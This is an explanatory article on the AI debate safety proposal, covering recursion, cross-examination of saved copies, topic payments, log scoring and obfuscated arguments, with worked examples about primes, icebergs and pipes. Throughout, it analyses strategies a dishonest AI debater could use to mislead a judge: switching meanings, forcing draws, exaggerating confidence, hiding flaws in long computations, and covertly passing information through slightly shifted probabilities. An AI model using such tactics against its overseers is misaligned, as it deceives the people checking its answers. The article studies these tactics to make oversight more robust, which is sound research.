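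The choice of the next topic matters a good deal with real people, because some disputes are far more confusing than others and the dishonest debater can look for the most confusing one. If honest debaters won despite this handicap, they should also win under a rule more favorable to them. The researchers would learn less if honest debaters lost, since the format might have been sound and the handicap too large. The team changed how debaters chose the next topic later that year.

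### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues show how the rounds fit together with a simple question about how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). The dishonest debater claims there are nine, and the honest debater objects that there are eight.

In the first round, the dishonest debater splits the range at 10 and says there are five primes in the lower half. To reach a total of nine, they need four more between 11 and 20, which is the correct number, so the error is entirely in the lower half. The honest debater objects that there are only four primes up to 10. Conceding this would reduce the dishonest debater's total to eight, so they challenge the objection, which becomes the subject of the next round.

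The second round is about whether there are five primes up to 10 or four. The dishonest debater, who defends five, splits the range again, this time at 5, and claims that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The first claim is true, since 2, 3 and 5 are prime. The second looks true if the judge counts 5 and 7. Together the claims count 5 twice, but a judge who looks at only one of them won't notice.

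Before making any objections, the honest debater asks the dishonest debater what "between 5 and 10" means in cross-examination. The dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and no greater than 10. Under this definition the two parts cover the range without overlapping, but the upper part contains only one prime, 7, so the honest debater objects to that count. If the dishonest debater had included 5, the upper part would have contained two primes, but the parts would have overlapped and their counts could not simply have been added together. The honest debater would then have objected to the structure of the argument instead.

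That objection becomes the subject of the third round. The dishonest debater has to defend the claim that there are two primes between 5 and 10, and the transcript now includes their own definition of "between". No objections remain, so the debate goes to the judge, who only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10. Since 6, 8 and 10 are even and 9 is three times three, only 7 is prime. The honest debater wins the round and therefore the debate.

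The dishonest debater would still have lost if they had chosen a different dispute. Suppose they had objected to the honest debater's claim that there are four primes from 11 to 20, said there are five, and picked that objection for the next round. They would then have had to say where the extra prime was, first by giving a smaller range and eventually by naming a number.

The example shows how the rules are meant to work, but it is not evidence that they do. A judge can count the primes up to 20, and a single question can settle what "between" means. Words such as "displacement" are harder to define. When a round takes one short claim about displacement out of a longer argument, the judge loses much of the context that would have clarified the word. The team found that recursion let dishonest debaters interpret an ambiguous claim in whatever way suited the current round.

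Barnes and colleagues don't report how often honest debaters won under the structured rules, or how those results compared with free-text debates. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team thought changing the rules had fixed the problem of debates "not focusing on the right thing." This was the researchers' own judgment after running many debates. The final rules also combined recursion with cross-examination, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from recursion.

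### What the judge should assume

In the last round of the primes debate, the judge learns that there is only one prime between 5 and 10. This alone is very weak evidence of how many primes there are up to 20. The judge hasn't checked the numbers from 11 to 20, and can conclude that eight is the better answer only by assuming that an opponent would have attacked any other false count.

Barnes told Filan that a debate transcript is meant to show the judge that an answer is correct if all the unchallenged claims are, not to make the judge understand why it is correct. Under these rules, a win is therefore generally good evidence only if the losing side played well and would have raised any serious criticism.

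The instruction to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest helps fill this gap, because an honest debater who understood the question would challenge a false claim. The assumption was true in the human experiments, but it could easily be false in AI training, where both systems may be lying.

Barnes and colleagues argued that even if the judge rules foolishly when both debaters lie, this doesn't change which strategy is best. Suppose the judge sides with an honest debater more than half the time against any dishonest strategy. A system facing an honest opponent then does worse by lying. Two lying systems would never settle on lying, because each could improve its chances by switching to honesty.

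The researchers were less sure that training would reach the end point described in this argument. Training usually changes a system in small steps, towards whatever wins slightly more often. A system that tells ten lies per debate won't suddenly become perfectly honest, so it needs to win more often when it tells nine. But a judge who follows the instructions can be relied on only to prefer a completely honest debater to a dishonest one. When both debaters lie, the judge may not consistently prefer the one who lies less. Barnes and colleagues worried that without such a preference, systems would struggle to learn honest strategies that win.

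A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' write-up thought that judges might reward partial honesty. If many debates end when one side catches the other in a lie, the debater who lies more will tend to get caught first, so telling fewer lies would help a debater win. The commenter added that this depends on how strict judges are about small points, because a debater caught on one will argue that it is irrelevant. Training might therefore still reward the kind of evasion that the structured rounds were supposed to prevent.

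If a debate ended early because the debaters had conceded every objection, Barnes and colleagues instructed the judge to assume that each objection would probably have turned out to be valid if debated, and that there were no further obvious objections the judge would probably have accepted. They were "pretty sure" that this was not the correct way to interpret a concession.

A debater may concede an objection simply because contesting it is riskier than conceding. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning. The dishonest debater, who has the other 10%, gains by raising any objection that would give them more than a 10% chance if it became the subject of the next round. Suppose they raise a poor objection that they would win 20% of the time. If the honest debater challenges it and the debate moves there, the honest debater's chance of winning falls to 80%. If the objection is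 about a minor point, conceding it might leave them with an 85% chance, so they concede. The judge then assumes that the objection was probably valid, although it had only a 20% chance of succeeding.

A better instruction is hard to write because judges and debaters respond to each other. If judges treat concessions as admissions of error, conceding hurts a debater's chances more, and the honest debater in this example might do better to challenge the objection after all. Concessions would then be rarer and mean something different, so judges should interpret them differently. The write-up left open how judges should interpret a conceded objection, a challenged one, or the absence of any objection.

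## What did cross-examination fix?

Recursion kept dishonest debaters on the subject, but it also made ambiguous claims easier to exploit. Barnes and colleagues found that seemingly straightforward phrases could have several reasonable meanings, and that the result of a debate could depend on which one the judge had in mind. In response, the team let each debater question a copy of the opponent from the time it made a statement, so that the copy didn't know what came later. They called this cross-examination, and Barnes told Filan in 2021 that it was the rule she was most pleased with.

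### Having it both ways

Suppose a dishonest debater wants to argue for Y, which is false. They claim that X is true and that X implies Y, and they word X so that it has two reasonable readings. The weak reading is true but doesn't imply Y, and the strong reading implies Y but is false. If the honest debater challenges X, the dishonest debater says they meant the weak reading. If the honest debater accepts X and challenges the step from X to Y, the dishonest debater says they meant the strong one.

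This is close to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. Anyone listening to the whole conversation might notice the switch. But in a debate with recursion, the judge mostly looks at the final round, which may be about X or about the step from X to Y, but not both. The dishonest debater therefore only has to defend one reading in front of the judge.

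The team ran into this problem in the iceberg debates. One debater argued that when the air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. In the earlier example of the ice cube with an air bubble, the volume of ice under water rises from 70 millilitres to 90, while the total displacement stays the same. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but no water spills. If it also includes the trapped air, water would spill if its displacement increased, but the displacement stays the same.

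The phrase has other readings too. The ice's displacement could mean the volume of ice below the waterline, or the volume of water that the ice's weight pushes aside, which is larger while the bubble is still helping the ice to float. "Weight" could also mean the iceberg's weight with or without the very slight lift from the surrounding air.

A judge can't simply rule against anyone who is ambiguous. With 250 characters for a whole argument, honest debaters are ambiguous as well.

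The honest debater can resolve an ambiguous term by asking the dishonest debater what it means, if the term has only two readings and the question comes early enough. Once the debate has moved to that term, the dishonest debater knows which reading is safe and will choose it. Asking about every doubtful phrase in advance would use up the judge's attention, and each answer would contain new words that might need explaining. If defining a concept precisely takes more text than the judge can read, at least two readings will always remain.

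The honest debater can instead tell the judge about the switch. Barnes and colleagues drafted such a reply for the iceberg debate, pointing out that the opponent had earlier argued that the total displacement increases but was now defending only an increase in the ice's displacement. Their reply takes about 220 characters, nearly the full limit for an argument. The judge, who may already be unsure what displacement is, has to compare two rounds to follow it. The team found that such replies didn't work reliably, and expected the problem to get much worse with concepts less familiar than volume.

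### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes wanted debaters to commit themselves before they knew where an attack would come. She told Filan that her first idea was to make them write down every claim they might need and use only those. But a debate can go in too many directions for anyone to write such a list, especially with an opponent looking for questions it doesn't cover. Barnes discussed the problem with Christiano, who mentioned it to Chelsea Voss. Voss had done a project on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that didn't know what came later.

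With AI debaters, developers could save a copy of the system whenever it makes a statement. Later in the debate, the opponent could ask that copy what it meant. The copy has only the debate up to its own statement, without the opponent's later challenges, so it can't pick the reading that suits the current round. A diagram in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) shows Bob questioning a copy of Alice from two moves earlier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes a slightly different version. At any point, a debater can erase the opponent's memory of the current debate, ask whether a statement is true or false, and use the answer in the main debate.

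Under the rules of February 2020, the cross-examiner picked an earlier claim, objection or answer and wrote a question of up to 200 characters, and the copy had 200 characters to reply. The cross-examiner could do this about ten times and choose which exchange to show the judge. The questioning happened outside the main debate, so it took very little of the judge's time. Debaters could also use it to find claims they both accepted, which the judge could then treat as true.

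Asking several copies the same question makes it risky to answer at random. If each copy picks between two readings at random, the chance that ten copies all agree is 1 in 512. But a debater who departs from their usual answer only one time in ten would get through ten questions without a contradiction about 35% of the time. Repeated questions can also help a dishonest questioner, who can ask an honest opponent the same thing ten times and show the judge the clumsiest reply.

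### Three replies in the iceberg debate

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater could ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" meant the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice. Barnes and colleagues considered three possible replies.

If the copies usually say that "displacement" refers only to the ice, the honest debater can accept that this displacement increases but dispute that water spills over. Water spills only if the total displacement increases, and according to the copies, the opponent was not talking about the total.

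If the copies usually say that "it" means the ice and the air, the honest debater instead challenges the earlier part of the argument, because the air escapes rather than sinking lower in the water.

The copies might also refuse to answer, or reject both readings. Barnes and colleagues hoped the honest debater could then rephrase the question to deal with any reasonable complaint. If that didn't help, the honest debater could quote the replies to show the judge that the opponent was being evasive. A debater who won't say whether a statement is true also shouldn't be able to use it in their own argument later, because the opponent can show the judge the earlier reply.

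When the copies give a clear answer, the honest debater can find out which meaning the opponent is committed to and steer the debate to the part of the argument that is false under that meaning. They no longer have to persuade the judge that the opponent has switched meanings. A refusal to answer is harder to deal with because the judge has to recognise it as evasion, and judges had often failed to penalise evasion in the free-text debates. Barnes and colleagues called their general case for cross-examination "hand-wavy" and thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the technique.

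### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect cross-examination to help. Without it, debate can't solve problems beyond PSPACE if the transcript is short enough for the judge to read. A computer could work out which side should win by going through every possible debate, keeping only the current transcript in memory and erasing part of it to try the next possibility. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but it needs only about as much memory as one transcript.

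The team's example of a problem too big for ordinary debate is a computation that runs for 2ⁿ steps, or about a trillion if n is 40. The contents of the computer's memory at any one step are too long to fit in the debate. The dishonest debater claims a false final result and describes the memory at the start, halfway through and at the end. If the debaters could write out the memory in full, the debate would work like the earlier search for a false count of primes, and after 40 rounds the dispute would be about a single step.

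The contents are too long to state in full, so the debaters can describe them only loosely. This does little harm in the first round, because only one halfway state follows from the true start, and it must differ in at least one bit (a single 0 or 1) from any state that would lead to the false ending. The honest debater asks for that bit and challenges whichever half the answer makes false.

After another round or two, the debate is about a stretch in the middle of the computation whose beginning, midpoint and end the debaters have described only loosely. An enormous number of midpoint states may fit some reading of the beginning, and an enormous number may fit some reading of the end, even if none fits both. The honest debater would have to ask far too many questions to find out which half is wrong.

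With cross-examination, the honest debater can question copies of the opponent as it was at the start of the debate, asking about any bit at any step of the computation. The copies aren't told which part of the computation is in dispute, so they can't adapt their answers to it. If they would usually give the same answer to each question, those answers form a complete record of the computation, even though nobody has written it down. A record that begins correctly and ends with a false result must contain a wrong step, and the honest debater can lead the debate to that step.

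The judge then has to check only the few bits involved in that step. If the dishonest debater changes one of them at the last moment, the honest debater can take several copies of its opponent from the start of the debate, ask them about that bit, and show the judge an answer that contradicts the new one.

The same idea works for proofs that are too long to write down, which is how cross-examination raises debate's theoretical limit to NEXP. Suppose Alice says she can colour a map in red, blue and green without giving any two neighbouring countries the same colour. The map is so big that nobody could write out the colouring. Her claim is false because four countries on the map all border one another. If Bob asks Alice about two of these countries in turn, she can name two different colours.

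Suppose Bob asks separate copies of Alice, each about only one country. If the copies all have the same colouring in mind, two of the four countries must have the same colour, and Bob can show the judge those two answers. If the copies are making up colours as they go, Bob can ask several of them about the same country until two disagree. Either way, the judge needs to read only two answers. As in the primes example, the theorem assumes that Bob can find those answers, however long the search takes.

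Around 1990, complexity theorists proved a similar result about cooperating witnesses. Someone who questions two witnesses separately can verify any "yes" answer to a problem in NEXP, but with a single witness they can do so only for problems in PSPACE. It is less clear how such theorems apply when the checker relies on human judgement, which has no precise mathematical definition. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that some of the main theorems about checking powerful systems become false if the computation can consult a "black box", such as a person's judgement. They add that a limited judge can still check such systems efficiently if the systems compete, as in debate.

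Some later theory uses the name "cross-examination" for a different procedure. The version in *Debate is efficient with your time* needs no saved copy, but one debater must write out an entire computation. The other points to a single error, and the judge checks only where the alleged error is, reading at most 23 bits for a circuit with a million logic gates. The paper's main result is about PSPACE rather than NEXP.

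### What the theory takes for granted

Like the PSPACE theorem, the NEXP result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a post that compares the theoretical reach of several training proposals, explains what such results mean. A proposal "accesses" a class of problems if a human who knew that the AI was playing perfectly could trust its answers to all of them, even without being able to check them.

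One reader objected that no physical machine could play perfectly on problems this hard, so the proofs don't establish that any system people could build would be safe. Another replied that it's still useful to know what perfect play would look like, and that they trusted learning algorithms more if these were proven to find the best strategy given unlimited resources, even though nobody has them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted that the earlier theory left open whether the dishonest side might have an advantage once debaters have realistic limits.

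The proof also assumes that each debater can predict the other. The honest debater can't ask about every bit of every step in the long computation, so they have to know in advance what the saved copies would say. Barnes and colleagues justified this by treating the two debaters as copies of the same system, each knowing everything the other knows. If the opponent would answer a question inconsistently, the honest debater is assumed to know how often it would give each answer.

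A reader of the write-up doubted that it was enough for the debaters to be copies, because two copies of a person racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and learn nothing about the other's. Someone replied in the comments that the debaters could share activations, the internal values a neural network computes, so that they would be more like one system consulted twice. The person replying was fairly uncertain about such details, but more uncertain about whether anything along these lines would work.

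A dishonest debater needs its copies to agree with one another, so that the opponent can't show a contradiction, but it also needs to be unpredictable to the opponent, which is itself a copy. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose if they choose different moves, and they can't coordinate in secret. If a team settles on rock, the other team will predict this and play paper. If the teammates choose at random, they will pick different moves two times out of three.

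The team thought cross-examination therefore had no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides used, at least one side would gain by switching. In training, the debaters might keep changing their strategies or behave in other strange ways. Barnes and colleagues also worried that dishonest debaters might use cross-examination to stall or confuse everyone until the debate ended in a draw. They had not found such a strategy, but planned to look for one.

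A debater who answers consistently may still be using its answers to pass the judge unrelated information. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analysed a later form of debate with cross-examination, in which one debater reports the probability of each successive bit of a computation and the other can stop the debate to dispute a report. Because small errors don't lose the debate, a debater can shift many of the reported probabilities slightly in one direction to convey information about something else, and still win with the right answer. Each round may carry only a tiny amount of information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This is a mathematical result, not an experiment with AI systems. Holland and colleagues suggest having the cross-examiner check for small errors that persist over many rounds, which would limit this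 strategy, although some hidden information might still get through.

### Copying a person

This could not be done directly in the human experiments, because nobody can save a copy of a person. The February 2020 write-up proposed two ways for people to imitate a saved copy.

The simpler method was backtracking. If a debater gave an unexpected answer to a question about an earlier statement, the players went back to the round of that statement. The debater confirmed what they meant, and the opponent could make different choices from that point on. In the iceberg debate, suppose the honest debater had expected "the iceberg" to include the air and had challenged the claim that its displacement increases. If the dishonest debater then said the phrase meant only the ice, the honest debater could go back and instead challenge the claim that water spills over.

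Once the players got through a debate without backtracking, each must have been able to predict the other's answers to all the questions they wanted to use, so both had in effect committed to those answers. But in principle a debate could take exponentially long, and a player who was losing could keep sending it back to an earlier round. The method therefore relied on players cooperating in good faith to explain what they meant, even while one of them was trying to deceive the judge. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano added that debaters should tell each other as much as possible in advance about how they would answer.

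The other method used teams of two and was meant to depend less on good faith. A and B debated while their partners, A* and B*, waited outside. The debaters could write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they meant. If A suspected that B's answer to a question had changed the meaning of an earlier statement, A could challenge the answer. B* would then come in, read the debate and the notes only up to that statement, and answer the same question. A* would read the whole debate and both answers, and guess which came from B*. If A* guessed correctly, A's team won the debate.

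The idea was that if B had tailored the answer to the current round, B* would often say something noticeably different. B could guard against this by choosing a meaning early and writing it down. One reader compared the situation to a guessing game in which you think of a word and others ask questions. You can cheat by changing the word whenever they get close, as long as the new word fits your earlier answers. But if your partner may have to name the word from your notes, you need to choose one at the start and stick to it.

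Readers soon found problems with the team version. Even if B is honest and both answers are the same, A* has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. A dishonest team with a 10% chance of convincing the judge should therefore challenge as soon as possible, even with no reason for suspicion. A rule that a wrong guess loses the debate wouldn't remove this incentive, because the team would probably lose anyway. One reader called this a "fatal flaw" and said a groundless challenge should have almost no chance of success.

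A challenge also lets A* read the whole debate, so a team could use one just to bring the absent partner up to date. Limiting each debate to one challenge might make things worse, because the dishonest team could use it early so that the honest team couldn't. Another reader worried that B* might predict how the debate would go and give the same self-serving answer as B. That reader suggested having A question B as soon as A suspected an ambiguity, with no rewinding, even if this made debates longer.

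One proposed fix removed the guess. A would ask a yes-or-no question about an earlier round, B and B* would answer separately, and A would win if their answers differed. The reader who suggested this noted that A could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest partners might disagree. Another reader pointed out that B and B* could agree always to say yes. Randomly reversing the question might prevent that, so that one partner hears "Is it a dog?" and the other "Is it not a dog?". But yes-or-no questions can't catch every kind of evasion, and with open questions someone has to decide whether a difference between answers matters. A* was there partly to decide this, since "dog" and "canine" might mean the same thing in one debate and not in another.

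By December, Barnes and Christiano were describing a simpler team version with no guessing, in which the teammate would see the debate up to the original statement and answer the cross-examiner's questions directly. This gave debaters a reason to write clear notes, and a team could no longer win by a lucky guess.

### Results in practice

In February 2020, Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination "also seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples, but they gave no figures. They also wrote that they had not tested the team version. They didn't say this about backtracking, so they had probably used it, but they didn't report how often players had to go back or whether anyone abused the rule.

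The December update lists ambiguity among the earlier problems and gives cross-examination as the solution. Barnes told Filan that the team thought changing the rules had fixed this problem too, but this was again the researchers' own judgement. Backtracking also tests only part of the idea. It shows whether an honest debater can win once the opponent has settled on a meaning, but it relies on the players to settle on one in good faith. An AI debater would have to learn from winning and losing that it does better by answering consistently, and the human experiments could not show whether it would.

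## Which further loopholes did the 2020 rules close?

Cross-examination can hold a dishonest debater to one meaning, but some dishonest strategies don't depend on ambiguity. A debater can mislead the judge with statements that are all clear and true, or avoid losing by dragging the debate out. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano listed several such problems and gave a new rule for each.

### True claims that mislead

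In the earlier ice cube example, the dishonest debater compared two correct volumes to argue that the water level falls. If the next round has to be about one of those volumes, the honest debater must either dispute a true statement or leave the argument unchallenged.

The rules of February 2020 let debaters object to the overall structure of an argument. Later that year, the team reorganised the rounds around questions. Each debater supported an answer to the main question with several sub-questions and answers, and the opponent could propose a different answer to any of them. If the answers to the sub-questions were all correct, the opponent had nothing to challenge, so the team added one more question to every round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" Barnes and Christiano called this meta-debate.

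In the ice cube debate, the honest debater could choose this extra question as the next topic, and the new round would be about whether the two volumes show that the level falls. The honest debater could ask how much of the cube was under water before it melted. The answer, 90 millilitres, is also the volume of the meltwater. The dishonest debater would then have to give a false figure for the submerged part or explain why the part above the surface matters. If that explanation also consisted of true but irrelevant statements, the honest debater could use the extra question again.

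The judge still has to understand why the comparison is wrong, but the honest debater now has a whole round to explain it and can ask their own questions about the right volumes to compare.

### Better answers instead of true claims

The team also had trouble with asking whether claims were true. Barnes gave Filan the classic example "the king of France is bald", even though France has no king. Filan thought the claim was false, which it is if it means that France has a king and he is bald. But "the king of France isn't bald" sounds wrong too, and debaters could spend a round arguing about this without telling the judge anything useful.

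Under the later rules, the judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. If the question is whether the king of France is bald, "France has no king" is a better answer than either "yes" or "no". Barnes told Filan that a debater with only vague knowledge could also win, by saying that something is probably the case and showing that the opponent's greater confidence isn't justified.

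The better answer depends on why someone is asking. Filan grew up in Australia and has Australian citizenship, but lives in the United States. "Yes" is a correct answer to "Is Daniel an Australian?", but it would mislead someone trying to find out where Filan lives.

The drawback of this flexibility is that a debater can argue that an answer is better for reasons that have little to do with the facts. Barnes mentioned policy debate, in which some teams argue that the judge has a moral duty to vote for them. She recalled a team arguing that its answer would make policy debate seem more fun, which would be good for students. Filan suggested telling judges to choose whichever answer corresponds more closely to reality. Barnes replied that debaters could still appeal to a judge's conscience. She also wouldn't want to forbid such appeals entirely, because people will also want to ask what they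 should do.

Comparing answers can be hard even when nobody brings up ethics. abramdemski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, pointed out that a judge may have to work out whether two answers really differ, whether both could be right, and how to weigh arguments that describe a problem in very different terms. Rohin Shah, who also took part in the discussion, agreed that this might not be easy but thought it helped that both answers addressed the same question.

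### Paying to choose the topic

The February rules let the dishonest debater choose the topic of each new round, as a temporary handicap for the honest side. It would be fairer for both debaters to propose a topic and the team to pick one at random. But the dishonest debater can then propose the current question again. To support the claim that there are seven primes up to 16, they could ask "How many primes are there up to 16?" and answer "seven". Whenever the team picks their proposal, the next round starts from the same question as the last, so the debate may never reach a question simple enough for the judge to decide.

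A debater who does this doesn't win, but may get a draw. Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about forced draws as about dishonest wins, because "if your debates just draw all the time, this is unusable". A draw doesn't tell the judge which answer is better. Draws also weaken the incentive to be honest. Suppose a win adds one point, a loss subtracts one and a draw is worth nothing. Two equally skilled honest debaters will average zero points against each other. A liar who can always force a draw will also average zero, so an AI system would gain nothing by learning to be honest.

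To fix this, the team deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the topic. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they would accept the deduction. If only one would, that debater chooses. If both would, one of them is picked at random to choose, and if neither would, the debate ends.

An example with invented numbers shows why this favours honesty. Suppose a debater gives up 1 point to make each choice and earns 10 for exposing a false claim. Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, and Bob, the honest debater, knows where her error is. He makes four choices in a row, which leave Alice defending the claim that 15 is prime. Bob has given up 4 points and earned 10, so he is 6 points ahead.

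Now suppose Alice truthfully says six, and Bob is the dishonest one. He can also give up 4 points to follow her counts down to a single number, but every count he reaches will be correct. He ends up 4 points behind, before losing anything for his wrong answer. If he keeps reopening the same question for 20 rounds, he will be 20 points behind.

The number of points deducted for each choice matters. A range of a billion numbers takes thirty rounds, so at 1 point per choice, an honest Bob would give up 30 points to earn 10 and would do better to let the lie pass. At a quarter of a point, he would give up only 7.5 points and still gain. But a smaller deduction also does less to deter stalling. If defeat takes 10 points from a liar, the liar could stall for 39 rounds at a quarter of a point each and give up slightly less than that. The deduction therefore has to suit the length of the debate,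 and Barnes and Christiano say only that it should be small.

Payments also discourage circular arguments, in which a debater supports one claim with a second and the second with the first. The honest debater can give a different answer and decline to pay. If the dishonest debater doesn't pay either, the judge sees two competing answers and has no good reason to trust the circular one. If the dishonest debater does pay, the next round brings them no closer to a claim the judge can confirm.

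Under the 2019 rules, whoever won the last round won the whole debate. In July 2020, Christiano told abramdemski that under the newer rules, debaters returned to the original question after debating a smaller one. They could make new arguments or concede, but anyone who had made an indefensible claim about the original question would eventually be penalized for it, on top of whatever they had won or lost in the smaller debate.

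abramdemski was concerned about debates with a known length, since a debater could save an indefensible claim for the end, when nobody had time to attack it. One remedy would be to end debates at a random time. Christiano replied that judges should simply be wary of late claims. With no rounds left, a judge should accept an argument only if its parts are self-evident, and should otherwise prefer "I don't know but I suspect X" to "definitely X".

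### Why overconfidence can win

Judges can reward an answer like "I suspect X" only if debaters can state how likely they think something is. But if the judge just picks a winner, the more confident debater has an advantage. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. When the claim turns out to be true, which happens 98% of the time, the dishonest debater's figure looks better. A system that learns to win as often as possible will therefore learn to exaggerate.

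The solution is to score debaters with a proper scoring rule, under which people get the best average score by stating the probability they actually believe. In the rule Barnes and Christiano chose, each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be the case. The honest debater, who said the claim was 98% likely to be true, scores ln 0.98 if it is true and ln 0.02 if it is false. Scores are never above zero, and a score closer to zero is better.

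| Stated probability | Score if true (98% of the time) | Score if false (2% of the time) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | ln 0.98 = −0.0202 | ln 0.02 = −3.9120 | −0.0980 |
| 99.99% | ln 0.9999 = −0.0001 | ln 0.0001 = −9.2103 | −0.1843 |

The averages weight each score by how often it occurs:

- For the honest debater, 0.98 × (−0.0202) + 0.02 × (−3.9120) = −0.0980.
- For the dishonest debater, 0.98 × (−0.0001) + 0.02 × (−9.2103) = −0.1843.

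The dishonest debater therefore does worse by about 0.086 points per claim on average, or 0.086 nats if the logarithms are natural. Over a hundred such claims, they would typically gain about 0.02 nats on each of the 98 true ones, or about 2 nats in all, and lose about 5.3 on each of the two false ones. This leaves them between 8 and 9 nats behind, even though they scored better on 98 of the claims.

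This calculation assumes that somebody eventually finds out whether each claim is true, but in a debate the judge's opinion may be the only thing available. If the judge's estimate replaces the outcome, the honest debater scores better only when the judge thinks the claim is less than about 99.6% likely to be true. A judge who feels almost certain would still reward the exaggeration, and few people can reliably tell 98% from 99.6%.

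### Claims that can't both be true

Probabilities can also misrepresent what the honest debater knows when two claims are connected. Suppose the dishonest debater says there are four primes in the lower half of a range and three in the upper half, for a total of seven. The honest debater has a good separate argument that the total is six, but hasn't been able to count either half. They know the two counts can't both be right, but not which one is wrong.

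If the honest debater thinks one of the two counts is wrong but can't tell which, they might give each a 50% chance of being right. Treated as independent, these answers suggest a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that both counts are right and the total is therefore seven. The debater actually thinks that chance is zero.

Under Barnes and Christiano's rule, when one debater writes a series of questions, both debaters answer each one assuming the writer's earlier answers were right. The honest debater can then give the first count a 50% chance of being right and the second a 0% chance if the first is right. Multiplying these gives a 0% chance that both are right, which is what the honest debater believes. The honest debater still can't tell the judge where the mistake is, and the 2020 rules did not solve that problem.

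### Which rules did people test?

Barnes and Christiano write that they found problems in debates between people and improved the rules to fix them. But they describe the complete set, which includes all the rules above, as rules for debates between machine learning systems. They don't say which of the new rules people had used in their debates.

People tested some version of the 2020 rules, which Barnes called "somewhat complicated" in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. According to Christiano's comments to abramdemski in July, the team told judges to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable. He said that in practice the more helpful debater usually won if their arguments were simple enough to settle in the time available, while the opponent's arguments would have sounded just as reasonable for the opposite claim.

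The evidence is weaker for some rules than for others. Barnes told Filan that the team had run into trouble with true and false claims before it switched to comparing answers. She explained the reasoning behind the payments, but didn't say how people behaved when they had to pay. Barnes and Christiano present the scoring rule as a way to train debaters to maximise their average score. They report no trial with people of either the scoring rule or conditional answers.

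The scoring rule would be hard to test with people in any case, because exaggeration is so rarely penalized. In a debate with five independent claims, each 98% likely to be true, there is about a 90% chance that all five are true, in which case the overconfident debater gets the better score. Someone who was overconfident in a dozen such debates would have roughly a 30% chance of never being penalized. An AI system that played many thousands of debates in training would be penalized repeatedly.

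## What is an obfuscated argument?

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a mistake, but neither can say where it is. The 2020 rules gave honest debaters several ways to show a judge a mistake, but the debaters still had to know where it was. The team first ran into such an argument in 2019, when Barnes was debating against herself.

### The two pipes

The debate was about which of two pipes squirts water further. Barnes and colleagues report that Barnes believed both pipes would have to squirt equally far if no energy were lost to friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. A sound argument that one pipe squirts further would therefore have to involve friction or some other loss of energy.

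But Barnes could also see an argument that didn't mention friction at all:

1. At a given height, the pressure in a moving fluid is lower where the fluid flows faster. This is Bernoulli's principle, which assumes that no energy is lost.
2. Applied to the pipes, the principle suggests that the pressure is higher in one of them.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
4. Water from that pipe therefore squirts further.

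The honest debater was pretty sure that the argument's conclusion was wrong, since it would make perpetual motion possible, but she couldn't say which step to challenge.

Recursion doesn't help here, because the honest debater doesn't know which claim to pick for the next round. Cross-examination lets the honest debater find out what the opponent means, but it doesn't help either, because the opponent didn't know where the flaw was. The theory behind cross-examination assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, which was true in this debate because Barnes was playing both.

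The honest debater could still have told the judge about perpetual motion and hoped this simpler argument would win. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on that, because the judge would then have to compare the overall strength of two large arguments. They wanted the result to depend on one very small claim, because they thought this approach was more likely to work for subjects the judge doesn't understand.

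### The long computation problem

The team called this the long computation problem. The theorems about PSPACE and NEXP assume that debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest debater can claim that a very long calculation supports their answer, and the honest debater won't know which part to dispute. Barnes and colleagues thought a dishonest debater could at least force a draw this way, and might even win, since the rules at the time treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

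One of the team's examples is a debate about whether any string of 0s and 1s passes a certain test. The honest debater has an argument that such a string must exist, but doesn't know what it is. You can know that something exists without being able to find it. For example, in a room of 367 people, at least two must share a birthday, and you can be sure of this before asking anyone.

The dishonest debater says that no string passes the test, and supports this by claiming that no string starting with 0 passes and that no string starting with 1 passes. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know how a passing string begins, so they have to guess which. If they guess wrong, the debate moves to a half that contains no passing string, where everything the dishonest debater says is true. If the strings have 20 digits and only one of them passes, the honest debater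 has to guess correctly 20 times in a row, and the chance of that is about one in a million.

Debaters can get stuck in the same way even when they know a lot about the subject. Barnes and colleagues imagine two debaters who can count things exactly in small intervals but can only estimate the count in larger ones. Both debaters also know the true total for one large interval. The dishonest debater claims a slightly higher total and has to say how many are in each half. This debater estimates both halves, works out how far the estimates fall short of the false total, and adds half of the shortfall to each. The two counts add up to the false total, and each is close to what the honest debater would have estimated, so the honest debater has to choose a half at random. The dishonest debater can then do the same thing again with that half.

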